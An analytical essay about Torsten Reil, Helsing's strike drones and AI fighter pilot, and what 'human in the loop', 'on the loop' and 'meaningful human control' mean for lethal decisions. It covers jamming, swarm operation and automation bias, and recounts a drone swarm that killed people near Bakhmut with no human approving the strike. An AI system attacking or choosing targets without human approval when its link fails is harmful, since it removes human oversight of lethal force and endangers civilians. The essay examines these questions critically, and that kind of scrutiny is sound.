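# Torsten Reil on autonomous weapons and human control over lethal decisions

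## Torsten Reil, Helsing and the meaning of human control

Torsten Reil is co-founder and co-chief executive of Helsing, a German company that makes military artificial intelligence, strike drones and autonomous aircraft. He holds that a human being must stay responsible for lethal force, while AI helps soldiers find targets, navigate, and keep weapons working under jamming, the radio interference that cuts a drone's link to its operator or its satellite navigation. His position matters more than a commentator's because his engineers build the systems that determine whether a drone waits for a person's approval. According to Calibre Defence, in *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK*, Helsing could technically let software make the decision to attack on its main strike drone, the HX-2. The company leaves that decision to people for ethical reasons, which is also what Western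 armed forces ask for, but it could change this policy, and its customers could press it to do so.

Reil has said little in public about human control, and much of what circulates as his view comes from colleagues. In Bloomberg's *AI Startup Helsing Is Now Making Attack Drones For Europe* (2024), he talks about deterrence and how little time there is. That article attributes the assurance that the drones keep "full human control and oversight" to the company, while the press release announcing the HX-2 (Helsing, 2024) attributes it to Gundbert Scherf, the other co-chief executive. Scherf also told *Der Spiegel* that "no machine makes a decision for itself", which osna.fm's *Kamikaze Drone Maker Helsing Calls for Europe to Arm NATO's Eastern Flank* reported in English. Reil may well agree with all of these statements, but "responsible", "control and oversight" and "no machine makes a decision"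 are different promises.

Reil trained as a computational biologist at Oxford and in 2001 co-founded NaturalMotion, a university spin-out that made animation software for films and games and later made its own games. Zynga bought it in 2014 for $527 million. In 2021 he started Helsing with Scherf, who had worked in the German defence ministry, and Niklas Köhler, a machine-learning engineer. He also sits on the innovation board of the Munich Security Conference, according to the podcast notes for 20VC's *Torsten Reil, Helsing Founder* (2024). Helsing began with software for other companies' aircraft and vehicles and started work on drones in late 2023. It had about 900 employees in 2025, and investors valued it at $18 billion in July 2026, as Singsit (2026) reported in *Defence AI company Helsing hits $18bn valuation in $1.8bn Series E*. Its products include the HX-2 and its simpler predecessor,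 the HF-1; Altra, software that connects reconnaissance with weapons; Centaur, an AI fighter pilot; and an underwater surveillance drone. It is also developing the CA-1 Europa, an uncrewed combat aircraft that it plans to fly in 2027. In October 2026 it added two missiles for intercepting fast attack drones, which cost under $100,000 each, according to Sprenger (2026) in *Helsing unveils interceptor missiles designed to chase Russia's fast-flying Geran drones*. They come with CONTRA, which hartpunkt described as an autonomous air-defence system in *CONTRA, AD-1 Inferno und AD-2 Ambush* (2026).

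### One attack, step by step

Soldiers call the steps of an attack the kill chain. Suppose a brigade wants to cut the road the other side uses to bring up ammunition, and it has one reconnaissance drone with a camera and one strike drone with a warhead.

1. Find. The reconnaissance drone passes a treeline and its camera catches a shape. Automatic target recognition, software that detects and classifies objects in sensor data, marks the shape as a truck.
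2. Identify. A person or a program has to settle whether this is an army truck or a farmer's, and note where it stands.
3. Track. The truck drives off. The reconnaissance drone follows and keeps its position current.
4. Decide. This truck becomes the target. The law of armed conflict puts its hardest questions here: whether the truck is a military objective, who else is nearby, and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive against the military gain.
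5. Strike. The second drone flies out, finds the truck again and dives. In the last part of the flight, terminal guidance (onboard tracking that steers the weapon to its target) does the flying.
6. Assess. Somebody checks what the strike did.

The example is close to real practice. A DW reporter joined a Ukrainian HX-2 crew near Pokrovsk for *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026). The commander described the task as destroying Russian logistics routes, and on a later flight the crew hit a truck. People were still needed for the last step because, according to the commander, the drone could pick out targets itself but could not tell whether one had already been destroyed.

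Hardly anyone objects to software taking over much of this chain, such as when a drone finds its own way round a hill. The legal debate centres on selecting a target and attacking it, which lawyers call the critical functions. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can do both without further human action. Speeding up the rest of the chain still affects those two functions. At a press day in July 2025, Reil and Scherf set out what they wanted AI to do for armies. Resilience Media reported that the aim on land was to solve the "fragmented kill chain". In the truck example, the fragments are two drone crews and a commander who pass one position between them. Joining them up saves minutes, but it can also remove some of the pauses in which a person might have looked again.

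Now run the strike three ways.

With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person approves that attack. The strike drone reaches the road, picks out the truck, sends back a picture and waits. The operator looks at the picture and approves or refuses the attack. If the operator approves, the drone can finish the dive by itself.

With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. For example, an operator tells a drone to attack military trucks on a stretch of road. The drone finds one, shows it on the screen and starts its attack. It destroys the truck unless the operator presses stop within, say, ten seconds.

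With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve the attack or stop it. The operator draws a box on the map and launches the drone, which attacks whatever in the box fits its description of a target. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes what was probably the first lethal case, two years earlier. A swarm of ten drones came down on a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine and killed at least two combatants, whom AI had identified as targets. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the method, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead".

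Jamming shows why the difference between the first two arrangements matters. Suppose it cuts the link just as the drone reaches the truck. A drone that needs approval to attack will not receive it and, if it works as designed, will not attack. A drone that attacks unless its supervisor stops it will go ahead, and the supervisor can no longer intervene. An on-the-loop weapon can thus become an out-of-the-loop weapon mid-flight, unless its makers have programmed it to break off when the link fails. Commanders whose drones lose their links every day have a reason here to want more autonomy, while lawyers have a reason to ask first what a weapon does when it loses contact.

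The labels are less reliable than the sequence of events. UAS Vision reported in *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status* that Helsing sees the HX-2 as a weapon with an operator *on* the loop. But the article describes an operator who gives the launch command and later confirms that the drone has found the right target, and the drone attacks only after that confirmation. By the definitions above, that is a human *in* the loop, and Calibre Defence also calls it that. "On the loop" most likely refers to the flying, which the operator no longer does, but a reader who knew only the label would misunderstand who approves the strike.

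### Deciding, supervising and being responsible

Public statements about armed drones often merge three claims: that a human decides on each attack, that a human supervises the attacks, and that a human is responsible for them afterwards. Scherf's "full human control and oversight" seems to cover deciding and supervising, while his "no machine makes a decision" concerns deciding. The position that a human must stay responsible, taken literally, is about responsibility afterwards, and a human can be responsible for an attack that no human decided on or supervised.

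In the road example, the out-of-the-loop strike could go wrong. At noon a captain orders the launch, with instructions to attack trucks on this road for one hour. At twenty past twelve the drone dives on a truck and kills a farmer. Nobody had seen the truck, so nobody decided to attack it, and nobody supervised the attack because the drone had no link. The captain is still responsible. She chose the weapon, the road and the hour, she knew or should have known that farmers drive there, and her superiors or a court can hold her to account. Her state also has to answer for what its forces did. Her personal guilt is less certain than if she had knowingly fired on a farmer, because criminal law generally requires intent or something near it. If the software failed in a way that no one could have foreseen, she may have a good defence. A ministry or company can therefore keep a promise that a human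 remains responsible even if nobody looks at the truck before the drone attacks it.

Some writers accept this openly. *Drone warfare with a moral code*, published in Engelsberg Ideas, argues that people are moving from in the loop to on the loop, where they set the rules in advance and watch. It holds that they remain responsible, though each is now "a supervisor rather than a participant", and it attributes the change to the battlefield rather than to a failure of policy. There is a fair argument for this view. A gunner who shells a crossroads beyond the horizon doesn't see who is standing there, and the law has never required somebody to watch each shell land. A drone that can tell a truck from a tractor might well kill fewer bystanders than the shell.

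The comparison is limited, though, because a person chose the shell's destination for a reason, whereas the drone selects among objects its user has never seen. At noon, the captain therefore has to make a judgement that covers everything that might come down the road before one o'clock. She may be able to do that for an empty military track, but it is hard to see how anyone could do it for a whole district over a week. Much of the dispute about autonomous weapons is about whether a decision made in advance about a kind of target counts as a decision about the particular target.

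Having a human decide each attack has its own weakness, because an operator who has confirmed forty correct targets since dawn may confirm the forty-first without really looking. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Helsing concedes the problem in the ethics statement on its website, writing that a human's effectiveness in scrutinising AI depends strongly on mental workload, fatigue, how reliable the AI seems and how the interface is designed. The statement does not carry Reil's signature. It is a useful admission from a manufacturer, because it means that a buyer can learn very little from the words "human in the loop" until somebody has measured how often tired operators reject a wrong target.

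### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013 to address this weakness. The group is named after the article of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that obliges states to check whether new weapons are lawful. The British government had said that its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 replied that this promise left unclear what the human would do, and asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks.

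Heather Roff and Richard Moyes later set out the reasoning for the group. They argued that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, but that a person who presses a fire button because a computer signals it, without understanding the situation, does not meaningfully control the attack either. The word "meaningful" excludes this second case by requiring that people have enough information, time and power to intervene.

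A case from 1983 illustrates all three. Stanislav Petrov, an officer in the Soviet air-defence forces, received alarms of an imminent nuclear attack. The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* recounts that Petrov understood the limits of the machine's analysis, had 30 minutes to decide, and correctly judged that the system was malfunctioning. An operator with a grainy picture of a truck and ten seconds to press stop has the power to intervene but little else. *Seven Myths* concludes more broadly that it is potentially disastrous to assume that any human in, on or near the loop can oversee complex systems, especially those that include AI.

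How much information and how much time are enough has stayed unclear. Researchers at the University of Bonn, in *Scenarios of Interaction*, observe that the phrase has a calming effect in public debate while its criteria often remain vague, and in November 2026 the legal scholar Marxsen (2026), in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*, still found that its contours needed sharpening. The most usable breakdown comes from the research service of the German parliament, the Bundestag, in *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026). Its authors work through five criteria:

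- information about the system and an understanding of it;
- predictability;
- monitoring, with the possibility of stepping in;
- interventions that actually take effect;
- attribution of responsibility.

In the road example, the first item would mean that the captain knows which civilian vehicles the software mistakes for army trucks. The fourth would mean that a stop command reaches the drone while the dive can still be aborted. Responsibility is one of the five items. The paper treats swarms and weapons that have lost their data link as special cases.

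The phrase reached the United Nations in Geneva in 2014, when states began to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as booby traps, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A formal group of government experts took over the talks in 2017. In 2019 the treaty's member states endorsed eleven guiding principles, which are not legally binding. The first is that the law of armed conflict applies in full to these weapons. The second, which is closest to Reil's position, is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, since nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. This holds for the weapon's whole life cycle, from development to use. The third, added in 2019, is that the interaction between human and machine must ensure compliance with the law, though it can take various forms and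 happen at various stages. The fourth calls for a responsible chain of human command and control.

The phrase "meaningful human control" is not in the eleven principles, because the talks work by consensus and several governments, including the United States, did not want it. Most of what the states could agree on was the third of the claims above. The captain who launched at noon can meet the second and fourth principles, since she gave the order within a chain of command and is accountable for it. Whether she meets the third principle depends on the road, the hour and the software. The states did not settle whether anyone had to see the truck first.

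## AI that informs a human decision, 2021 to 2024

Reil traces his interest in defence to 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea. He was alarmed by the "lack of reaction by European and Western governments in general", according to remarks collected by Contrary Research, the research arm of an American venture capital firm. Reil could not understand why Google employees protested in 2018 against a contract their company had with the Pentagon. He argued that people who want to live in free societies have to be able to protect them, and asked, "if the best Google engineers are not prepared to work on this, who is?"

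The contract was for Project Maven. *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, by the political theorist Elke Schwarz, describes Maven as software that picks out and tracks possible targets in drone footage, while a person triggers any lethal action. So Google's staff were protesting against a system that kept a human in the loop. Reil's answer, that somebody has to do this work, is a reason to build military AI in general. It applies equally to a weapon that attacks by itself, so he needs another premise to rule that weapon out.

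Helsing sells only to democracies, and its ethics statement says the aim is to "give sovereign democracies control over the ethical decisions and trade-offs involved". This means control by a government. An elected parliament decides what its army's weapons may do, and it could allow a drone to attack trucks without a human's approval. The United States is a democracy, and in Geneva it did not want the phrase "meaningful human control". Helsing's rule usefully keeps its software away from dictators, but it doesn't specify what a soldier has to do before the weapon attacks.

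To decide which democracies it would sell to, Helsing started from the Democracy Index, a ranking of countries published by *The Economist*'s research division. Reil explained on 20VC that countries at the top and bottom of the index are easy to judge but those in the middle are harder, so the company also considers factors such as changes of government and membership of democratic alliances. The index does not cover the moral standards a country keeps to in war, as Contrary Research points out, and those standards matter more than the ranking to anyone living under the drones. Helsing discusses difficult cases in ethics workshops for the whole staff, and Reil named the work on strike-drone software as a recent example. The founders make the final decision on who may buy.

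### From the sensor to the screen

In these years Helsing mostly wrote software for other companies' equipment, and much of it produced information for a person to act on. The clearest example is Cirra, which Helsing unveiled in December 2024. A fighter jet's receivers pick up radar waves from the ground. Older equipment compares these signals with a library of known radars, which fails when a modern radar changes its signal through software. Cirra uses deep learning to classify the unknown signal, then assesses for the pilot how serious the threat is and what the radar's operators seem to intend. The pilot decides whether to turn away, jam the radar or attack it. After the flight, a ground station analyzes the recordings to improve the next response.

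Niklas Köhler, the third founder, previously worked in medical AI. He told an interviewer that the method for detecting drones is "not so dissimilar from how you would find cancer in large CT scans". The comparison is fair for the mathematics, but a radiologist who doubts the software can order a biopsy and wait for the result, while a pilot being tracked by an unknown radar has only seconds to respond and can't order another test.

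Altra, the software for land forces, covers more of the kill chain. It merges what several drones and human spotters see into one picture, identifies and locates targets, recommends which to hit first, and helps assign them to a gun or a strike drone. It can also correct artillery fire automatically. Scherf argues that it gives operators "more time to make decisions" and makes them more precise and more lethal. Contrary Research describes the benefit as faster kill chains "without requiring full operator control at every stage".

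Both descriptions could be right. Suppose the software cuts the time needed to locate a truck from ten minutes to one. The commander can use the nine minutes saved to find out who is in the truck or to attack more trucks. The choice depends on the commander's orders, and a brigade under fire has strong reasons to attack more trucks.

### Reil's ethical case for autonomy

On 11 December 2024, the same month Helsing announced the HX-2, the podcast 20VC published a long interview in which Reil argued for autonomy on grounds that go well beyond informing people. An automated summary of the episode gives the steps of his argument but not his wording.

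Reil said that Russia and Iran already build strike drones in large numbers, and that Russia's software keeps getting better. Democracies will therefore face masses of autonomous machines, sent by governments that may not share their ethical limits. Tanks and artillery are poorly suited to this threat, because enough cheap drones will saturate any defence. Parts of the front become no-go zones for people, as they already have in Ukraine, and war becomes "contactless". This readily leads to the moral conclusion that a government does its soldiers a serious wrong if it sends them into such a place when it could send machines.

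This is a strong argument for keeping soldiers out of the zone, but a remotely controlled drone can do that without autonomy. Jamming makes autonomy necessary, because a drone that has lost both its operator and its satellite navigation has to find its own way. Reil described jamming stations every few kilometres along the Ukrainian front. He also expected a single operator to control several drones, perhaps as early as 2025, which would require the drones to do most of their own flying.

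The case for autonomous attack also depends on the premise that waiting for a person's approval would lose the fight, either because the link is dead or because the other side's machines are too fast. Reil came close to this premise when he said that countering such systems takes the speed of software. It is most convincing for air defence. A gun that shoots down incoming drones without human approval is destroying machines, if it classifies correctly, and naval systems such as Phalanx already do this within seconds. The premise is much weaker for a strike on a truck with a driver in it. Reil's argument rests on what a state owes its own soldiers and does not cover the driver, who may turn out to be a farmer.

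The harm from a wrong classification also depends on how empty the battlefield is. Reil pictured drones and artillery fighting each other across empty land, where a mistake might mean losing a drone and little else. But it came up in the same conversation that battles tend to happen near ports, roads and landmarks, where people live.

The summary includes no remark from Reil on whether a person must approve each attack, and the topics on 20VC's own page include the role of AI and autonomy in war but not that question. Reil did call swarms of autonomous drones a concern. He also warned that adversaries may take shortcuts that democracies refuse, which could put democracies at a disadvantage, so he evidently thinks there should be some limits. His remedy is technological leadership, meaning equipment so good that democracies can keep their scruples and still win. That leaves open the harder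 case, in which they would still lose the battle because of those scruples.

### Whether a human decision is enough

Schwarz argues that even when a person approves every attack, that approval protects people much less than it seems to. According to EISA's *What is...the Role of Automation in War?*, she is vice-chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons.

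She argues against seeing targeting software as a tool that does what its user wants, as a rifle more or less does, because the software shapes what the user sees before the user starts to think. One of her examples is ATLAS, a US Army programme that aimed to let ground vehicle crews acquire, identify and engage targets three times faster than by hand. It shows the gunner a list of "objects of interest" to choose from, and the gunner pulls the trigger. Everything on the list already looks like a target, and the gunner is unlikely to give much thought to anything missing from it.

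Schwarz then considers how the gunner thinks. Following the roboticist Noel Sharkey, she distinguishes slow, deliberate reasoning from the fast, automatic reasoning people use for everyday tasks. Automatic reasoning suppresses doubt, fits fragments of information into a familiar story and ignores missing evidence. Schwarz explains automation bias by people's tendency to stay with automatic reasoning when time is short and a computer has already proposed an answer. The bias also affects people whose whole job is to review the machine's decisions.

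The operator usually can't see why the software chose a target, either. Schwarz contrasts this with a human commander, whose background and biases the operator may know well enough to challenge a strike order that looks prejudiced. Software trained on skewed data can recommend the same strike without giving the operator any such clue. She cites an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from dogs but was really detecting snow in the background.

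That last example is more encouraging than she allows. The researchers who built the classifier, Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, had chosen the photographs so that it would go wrong, and people spotted the fault much more often once they saw which parts of a picture the program had relied on. A well-designed screen can apparently restore some of an operator's judgement. Schwarz concedes that training can too, but points out that AI systems depend on frequent updates, so operators may never develop a stable sense of when the software fails. This is awkward for Helsing, because Reil presented how quickly his engineers revise and test their drones as one of the company's strengths.

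In a hypothetical example, the software marks 200 vehicles as military in a month, ten of them wrongly, and a human operator approves every attack. A rested operator with a clear picture and a minute for each vehicle rejects eight of the ten, and the drones hit two civilian vehicles. At the end of a fourteen-hour shift, with eight seconds for each vehicle, the same operator rejects two, and the drones hit eight.

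If better software is wrong about one vehicle in a thousand, the operator may work for months without seeing an error, and will have learned that checking is a waste of time. Yet civilians would be safer with that software and no check than with the worse software and the rested operator, who still lets through two errors in 200 vehicles. This case challenges the view that human approval is what protects civilians.

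Schwarz would probably reply that counting errors misses her point. She thinks killing should remain a troubling act, and that people who only confirm recommendations will lose the ability to judge when not to kill, out of pity or because something about the scene is wrong. That is a serious worry, and some of her evidence comes from the military. She cites Hugh Gusterson's account of drone warfare, in which operators interpret ambiguous information to fit their initial assumptions and ignore the gaps, and a 2017 study by Ilse Verdiesen, which found that military personnel especially see autonomous weapons as having a mind and agency. But she gives no figures for how often operators approve a wrong target proposed by software. She also doesn't compare the operator with a frightened soldier with binoculars and no software, who also mistakes tractors for trucks. Her argument shows that a person's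 approval is a weak safeguard by itself. She would need tests of operators using such systems to support her larger conclusion, that nobody can ensure the conditions for moral judgement in them. She still wants to keep meaningful human control as a legal minimum.

### Blame without control

In 2016 a Tesla driver was relying on the car's automated driving when a white trailer crossed the road against a bright sky. The software failed to recognise the trailer, the driver was distracted, and the crash killed him. He had formally been in charge throughout. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses to protect the passengers. The nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

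The operator at the end of the fourteen-hour shift is in the same position. When investigators ask who killed the farmer, they will find her time-stamped approval in the log. The commander who set the length of the shift is further from the event, as are the ministry that bought the system and the engineers who set the confidence threshold for marking a truck. Schwarz takes her test of responsibility from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. It requires that a person have adequate knowledge, be able to foresee the likely outcome, and decide by a process that is their own. The operator has eight seconds and doesn't know what the software tends to confuse, so she arguably meets none of these conditions.

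Reil's principle that a human must stay responsible protects people only if the responsible person had the power to prevent the mistake. Often that will be the commander, who chose the pace and the staffing. Armies have a chain of command partly so that superiors can be held responsible for their subordinates' mistakes, but this doesn't happen automatically, and a log that records only the operator's click makes it easier to blame the operator alone.

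Helsing accepts much of Schwarz's psychology, as its admission about tired and overloaded operators shows. In the same ethics statement, Helsing calls the human in the loop a "well established" topic and says it has to build solutions to the problem of scrutiny every day. It does not say what those solutions are. It also does not promise that a person will approve each attack, set a minimum time for looking at a target, or commit to publishing how often operators catch the software's mistakes. It would not be hard to measure that rate in a simulator by mixing wrong targets with right ones and counting how many of the wrong ones operators catch at the end of a long shift.

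The statement also calls for technology that is "understandable, transparent and auditable". If applied seriously, this would help the operator a great deal, because an auditor could reconstruct what was on her screen and how long she had. But Helsing names no auditor, and the transparent and standardised ethics processes it promises are internal and concern the choice of customer countries.

In an older version of the same page, Helsing described its business as improving "existing hardware assets". In the newer version, it says it also deploys "our own software-defined hardware", which includes strike drones. The ethics text is identical in both versions.

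## Strike drones, jamming and one operator for many weapons, December 2024 to early 2026

Jamming can cut a drone's satellite navigation or its link to the operator. Losing the link matters more for human control, because the operator can no longer tell the drone whether to attack, even though it may still be able to determine its exact position.

### How the HX-2 attacks

The HX-2 weighs 12 kg, carries a payload of up to 4 kg and can fly up to 100 km. It can navigate without satellites. According to Calibre Defence, a downward-facing camera picks out hundreds of terrain features, and the software compares them with a digital map stored on board.

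Helsing claimed a "100% strike rate" after three weeks of trials in Portugal, as Rozouvan (2026) reported in *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*. Some targets were moving, and jamming blocked satellite navigation all the way to the target. But a drone could pass that test with its operator connected throughout.

Results from the front are less clear. Militarnyi's *WELT* relays a report in the German newspaper *Die Welt* that HX-2s in Ukraine were only 35% accurate. Helsing replied that the drone had hit close to 100% of the time in military trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya. The HX-2 passed German live-fire trials in November 2026, but the procurement office disclosed neither the number of shots nor the success rate, according to Höller (2026), in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*. None of these figures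 measures how often the drone hits something other than what its operator approved, which would be more useful for assessing human control.

According to UAS Vision, Niklas Köhler told journalists that an attack begins with a target report, which gives the drone coordinates and a description such as "main battle tank in position". The drone flies to the area and uses automatic target recognition to look for the target. A human operator approves the attack by confirming what the drone has found, and the drone does everything after that alone.

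Köhler considers the last three seconds the hardest. The drone is diving at up to 220 km/h and has to correct within milliseconds for the wind near the ground, its own speed and any movement of the target, so a person could hardly help. Hills and trees often block the signal of a low-flying drone, but terminal guidance keeps working without the link. Losing the link therefore changes little if the operator has approved the attack and the drone is already tracking the target.

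### Two accounts of a lost link

The public descriptions differ on what happens if the link fails earlier. According to Helsing's product text, quoted by the technology site Wccftech, the HX-2 can "search for, re-identify and engage targets even without a signal". When the drone came out, Rozouvan, in *Helsing to mass-produce AI-enabled HX-2 UAV in UK*, took the company's information to mean that a drone cut off from its operator could still search for, identify and attack targets. On that reading, the drone does not need a person to make the final decision to attack.

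Helsing's vice-president of sales, Simon Brünjes, gave a different account at the company's press day in July 2025. According to Resilience Media's *The Long Read* (2025), he told reporters that a person has to sign off each attack. A drone whose link fails breaks off and flies back to wherever it last had a connection with the command post, and a person then has to decide again. Brünjes said this was partly to protect civilians in Ukraine, where he had seen targets near the front that were also close to kindergartens and civilian traffic.

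Timing probably explains most of the difference. Brünjes also said, according to the Odessa Journal, that once the system "locks onto a target, it remains locked" despite electronic countermeasures. He was talking about the older HF-1, whose software the HX-2 shares. His remarks together suggest that a drone turns back if it lacks approval, but carries on if it has approval and is tracking its target. "Re-identify" fits this reading better than "search for" does, since a drone can only re-identify something that somebody or something identified earlier.

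The functions in use may also depend on the customer. Fiorenza reports in *Ukraine conflict* that Brünjes listed automatic target recognition among the HX-2's capabilities but said Ukraine would not use it, to avoid hitting places such as kindergartens. The product text may therefore describe what the software can do, while Brünjes may have been describing what one army had switched on. Yet in 2026 the Ukrainian commander near Pokrovsk told DW that the drone could pick out targets itself. Either Ukraine had since decided to use the feature or the commander meant something narrower. It is also possible that Brünjes's abort rule described the HF-1, because the HX-2 was still going through qualification in Ukraine in July 2025.

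It is unclear whether the abort rule is fixed in the software or a setting that customers can change, and whether German and Ukrainian HX-2s behave the same way. It is also unclear what the drone does if the link fails after the operator approves the attack but before the drone starts tracking the target. That gap could be long. Brünjes said that requiring human sign-off means extending the space between the target and the decision, presumably because jamming tends to be worst near the target and the operator has to decide while the link still works.

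### What the operator approved

Suppose an operator approves an attack on a truck when the drone is still 10 km away. At 220 km/h the drone needs about 2 minutes 45 seconds to get there, and longer in practice, because that is its top speed in the final approach. If the truck is doing 30 km/h, it covers about 1.4 km in that time. If it can turn off in any direction, it may be anywhere in a circle of about six square kilometres when the drone arrives.

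The operator may have meant to approve an attack on that particular truck, which requires the drone to keep it in view or recognise it again. A small drone's camera would struggle to make out a truck at 10 km, so the operator probably judged it from a reconnaissance drone's picture, and the strike drone has to find the truck itself. This may go well if there is only one truck on the road, but if there are three, the software has to work out which one the operator saw. If it accepts any truck that fits the description, the operator has in effect approved a type of object within an area, which is close to drawing a box on a map and launching, though with a smaller box and a shorter wait.

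If the operator had waited until the drone was 1 km away, the flight would have taken 16 seconds and the truck would have moved about 140 metres. The camera could probably have followed it the whole way. The distance matters much less for a tank dug into a treeline, which will most likely still be there after three minutes, though somebody may have walked up to it by then.

Future software could extend an approval further. Köhler gave the example of a crew that notices the drone and hides its vehicle behind smoke. Today the drone cannot correct for a vehicle that moves behind the smoke, and would miss. A later version might break off and attack again once the smoke clears. By then the vehicle may have driven off and another may have taken its place, or the crew may have got out to surrender. An army could make approvals expire after a set time or distance, or whenever the drone loses sight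 of the target. The public descriptions of the HX-2 mention no such limit.

### One operator, many drones

All this assumes an operator watching one drone. But when Helsing announced the HX-2, it said the weapon could form swarms "controlled by single human operators". At a London arms fair in September 2025, Gundbert Scherf said the aim of joint software with the Danish company Systematic was "less operators and more drones", as Rozouvan (2025) reported in *DSEI 2025*. A Helsing product director said missions could go ten times faster than when one operator flies one drone and reviews the pictures afterwards. The ground stations still let a person take control of a drone and designate its target, so the software allows someone to decide on each attack, but an operator running many drones has little time to do so.

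If 20 drones reach their targets within two minutes and one operator is responsible for them all, the operator has an average of six seconds for each. An operator who tries to keep up is at clear risk of automation bias. If a proper look takes 30 seconds, the operator can examine only four targets. With a human in the loop, each drone needs approval before it attacks, so at most four attack and the other 16 circle or turn back. With a human on the loop, the drones attack unless the operator stops them, so 16 attack targets that nobody has properly examined, along with any of the four that the operator did not stop.

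Reil may have accepted having a human on the loop, rather than in it, for large numbers of drones. According to a machine-written summary of his talk at the Bloomberg Tech Summit in London on 21 October 2025, he said that a human should stay in the loop or, for mass deployments, on the loop. The appearance itself is certain. Bloomberg's *Helsing Co-CEO Reil Warns of Defense Tech Bubble in Europe* (2025) and Semafor's *German defense tech co-CEO warns of 'bubble'* (2025) both led with his prediction that 80% of Europe's defence start-ups would fail. But the summary is the only known account of the remark about the loop, and there is no recording or transcript to check it against. Automated summaries can easily blur a qualification or add a term the speaker did not use. The summary is reason enough to ask Reil about the remark, but it is too weak as evidence to treat the wording as his settled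 view.

Even if the summary is accurate, the change may be smaller than it looks. In July 2025, MilitaryLeak (2025) already described the HX-2 as having a human "in or on the loop", and Meta-Defense (2025) used the same wording that November. Helsing has also called the HX-2 an on-the-loop weapon while describing an operator who confirms each target. If Reil meant "on the loop" in that sense, 20 drones would still need 20 confirmations. If he meant it in the usual sense, he was accepting attacks that no person had approved, because there would be so many of them.

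Reil's firmest statement that October was more cautious. He argued at the Resilience Conference that Europe should develop its own systems so that it controls the ethics as well as the technology, including "what degree of autonomy are we prepared to accept", according to Resilience Media's *Helsing CEO Torsten Reil Urges Europe to Build for Defence Tech Sovereignty* (2025). He left that degree for Europe to decide and set no upper limit himself. His 2025 *Financial Times* interview, which included the words "We have to be prepared", is not known to contain a clearer statement on lethal decisions.

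The case for relaxing approval in mass deployments is also weaker than it sounds, because large numbers of drones do not by themselves force an army to give up approving each attack. At the press day, Helsing's team said the German army alone might use up to 2,000 autonomous systems a day in a full-scale war with Russia. If every one of them reached a target and a person spent a minute on each, approval would take about 33 hours of work a day, or four or five people on eight-hour shifts. An army would need many more than five, because the operators could not all sit in one room and attacks come in bursts, but they would still be a tiny fraction of the people who build, transport and launch 2,000 drones. For the burst of 20 drones in two minutes, five operators would be enough to give each target its 30 seconds. Broken links are the harder problem, because adding operators does not help when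 a drone cannot connect to any of them.

### The CA-1 and Centaur

Air combat puts far more pressure on the decision to use lethal force. In September 2025 Helsing unveiled the CA-1 Europa, an uncrewed jet in the three-to-five-ton class that can fly alone or in a swarm, as Breaking Defense's *Germany's Helsing unveils AI enabled CA-1 Europa UCAV* (2025) reported. The company showed a full-size design study. Defence Industry Europe gives 2029 as the date for the attack version's initial operating capability. Centaur, Helsing's AI pilot, will fly the jet.

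Reporters at the July press day watched Centaur fight two retired fighter pilots in simulators. One pilot fired a rocket at the AI's aircraft, which turned away at the last moment. Stephanie Lingemann, who led Helsing's work on air combat, said no human could have calculated that turn, and that a human pilot would also have weighed the risk to his own life. She said Centaur can collect a million flight hours of training in 72 hours, while an experienced pilot retires with about 5,000. At the CA-1's unveiling, Reil said Centaur now exceeded human performance in test environments (Hitchcock, *Helsing Unveils CA-1 Europa, Its First AI-Powered Fighter Jet*, 2025). A year later, Helsing reported that Centaur had beaten real pilots several times in simulated dogfights (n-tv, *Helsings Drohnenjet düpiert in Simulation menschliche Piloten*, 2026).

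These results support letting software fly the aircraft, but they are much weaker evidence for letting it choose whom to shoot at. In a simulated duel the opponent is an enemy by definition, while a real pilot may first have to work out whether an aircraft is a fighter, an airliner or an ally with a broken transponder. Centaur could be the better pilot and still need somebody to tell it which aircraft are hostile. A person might do that before the fight begins and leave the manoeuvres and the timing of the shot to Centaur. How far such an approval should extend is the truck problem again, at jet speed. The CA-1 is also advertised for strikes deep behind the front, where it may have no communications link for hours.

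In its press release on the aircraft, Helsing promises a command system that lets operators plan, control and monitor "complex autonomous missions". This description leaves open who approves a shot. Reil discussed the jet again in February 2026 on the podcast Table.Today, in an interview that Table.Media's *Helsing* (2026) announced as a conversation about plans for the first flight. The interview is not known for any statement on lethal decisions.

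### If the enemy removes the human

Scherf's public position sounds much firmer than Reil's. In 2026, while the German army's purchase of the HX-2 still needed parliament's approval, he told *Der Spiegel*, "We do not build autonomous killer machines", and said that no machine in Helsing's system makes any decision. According to osna.fm's English account, *Helsing Founder Demands Europe‑Only NATO Armaments for the Eastern Front*, he said that AI spares soldiers from going through reconnaissance footage frame by frame and makes targeting more precise than people can under pressure.

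The second claim is too broad as a description of the HX-2. The drone chooses its route and classifies objects, and if Brünjes is right, it breaks off an attack when it loses contact. These are all decisions in the ordinary sense, and the last one protects people. Scherf presumably meant that no machine decides to attack. Höller likewise describes the HX-2 in late 2026 as a weapon whose human operator decides whether to authorise a strike.

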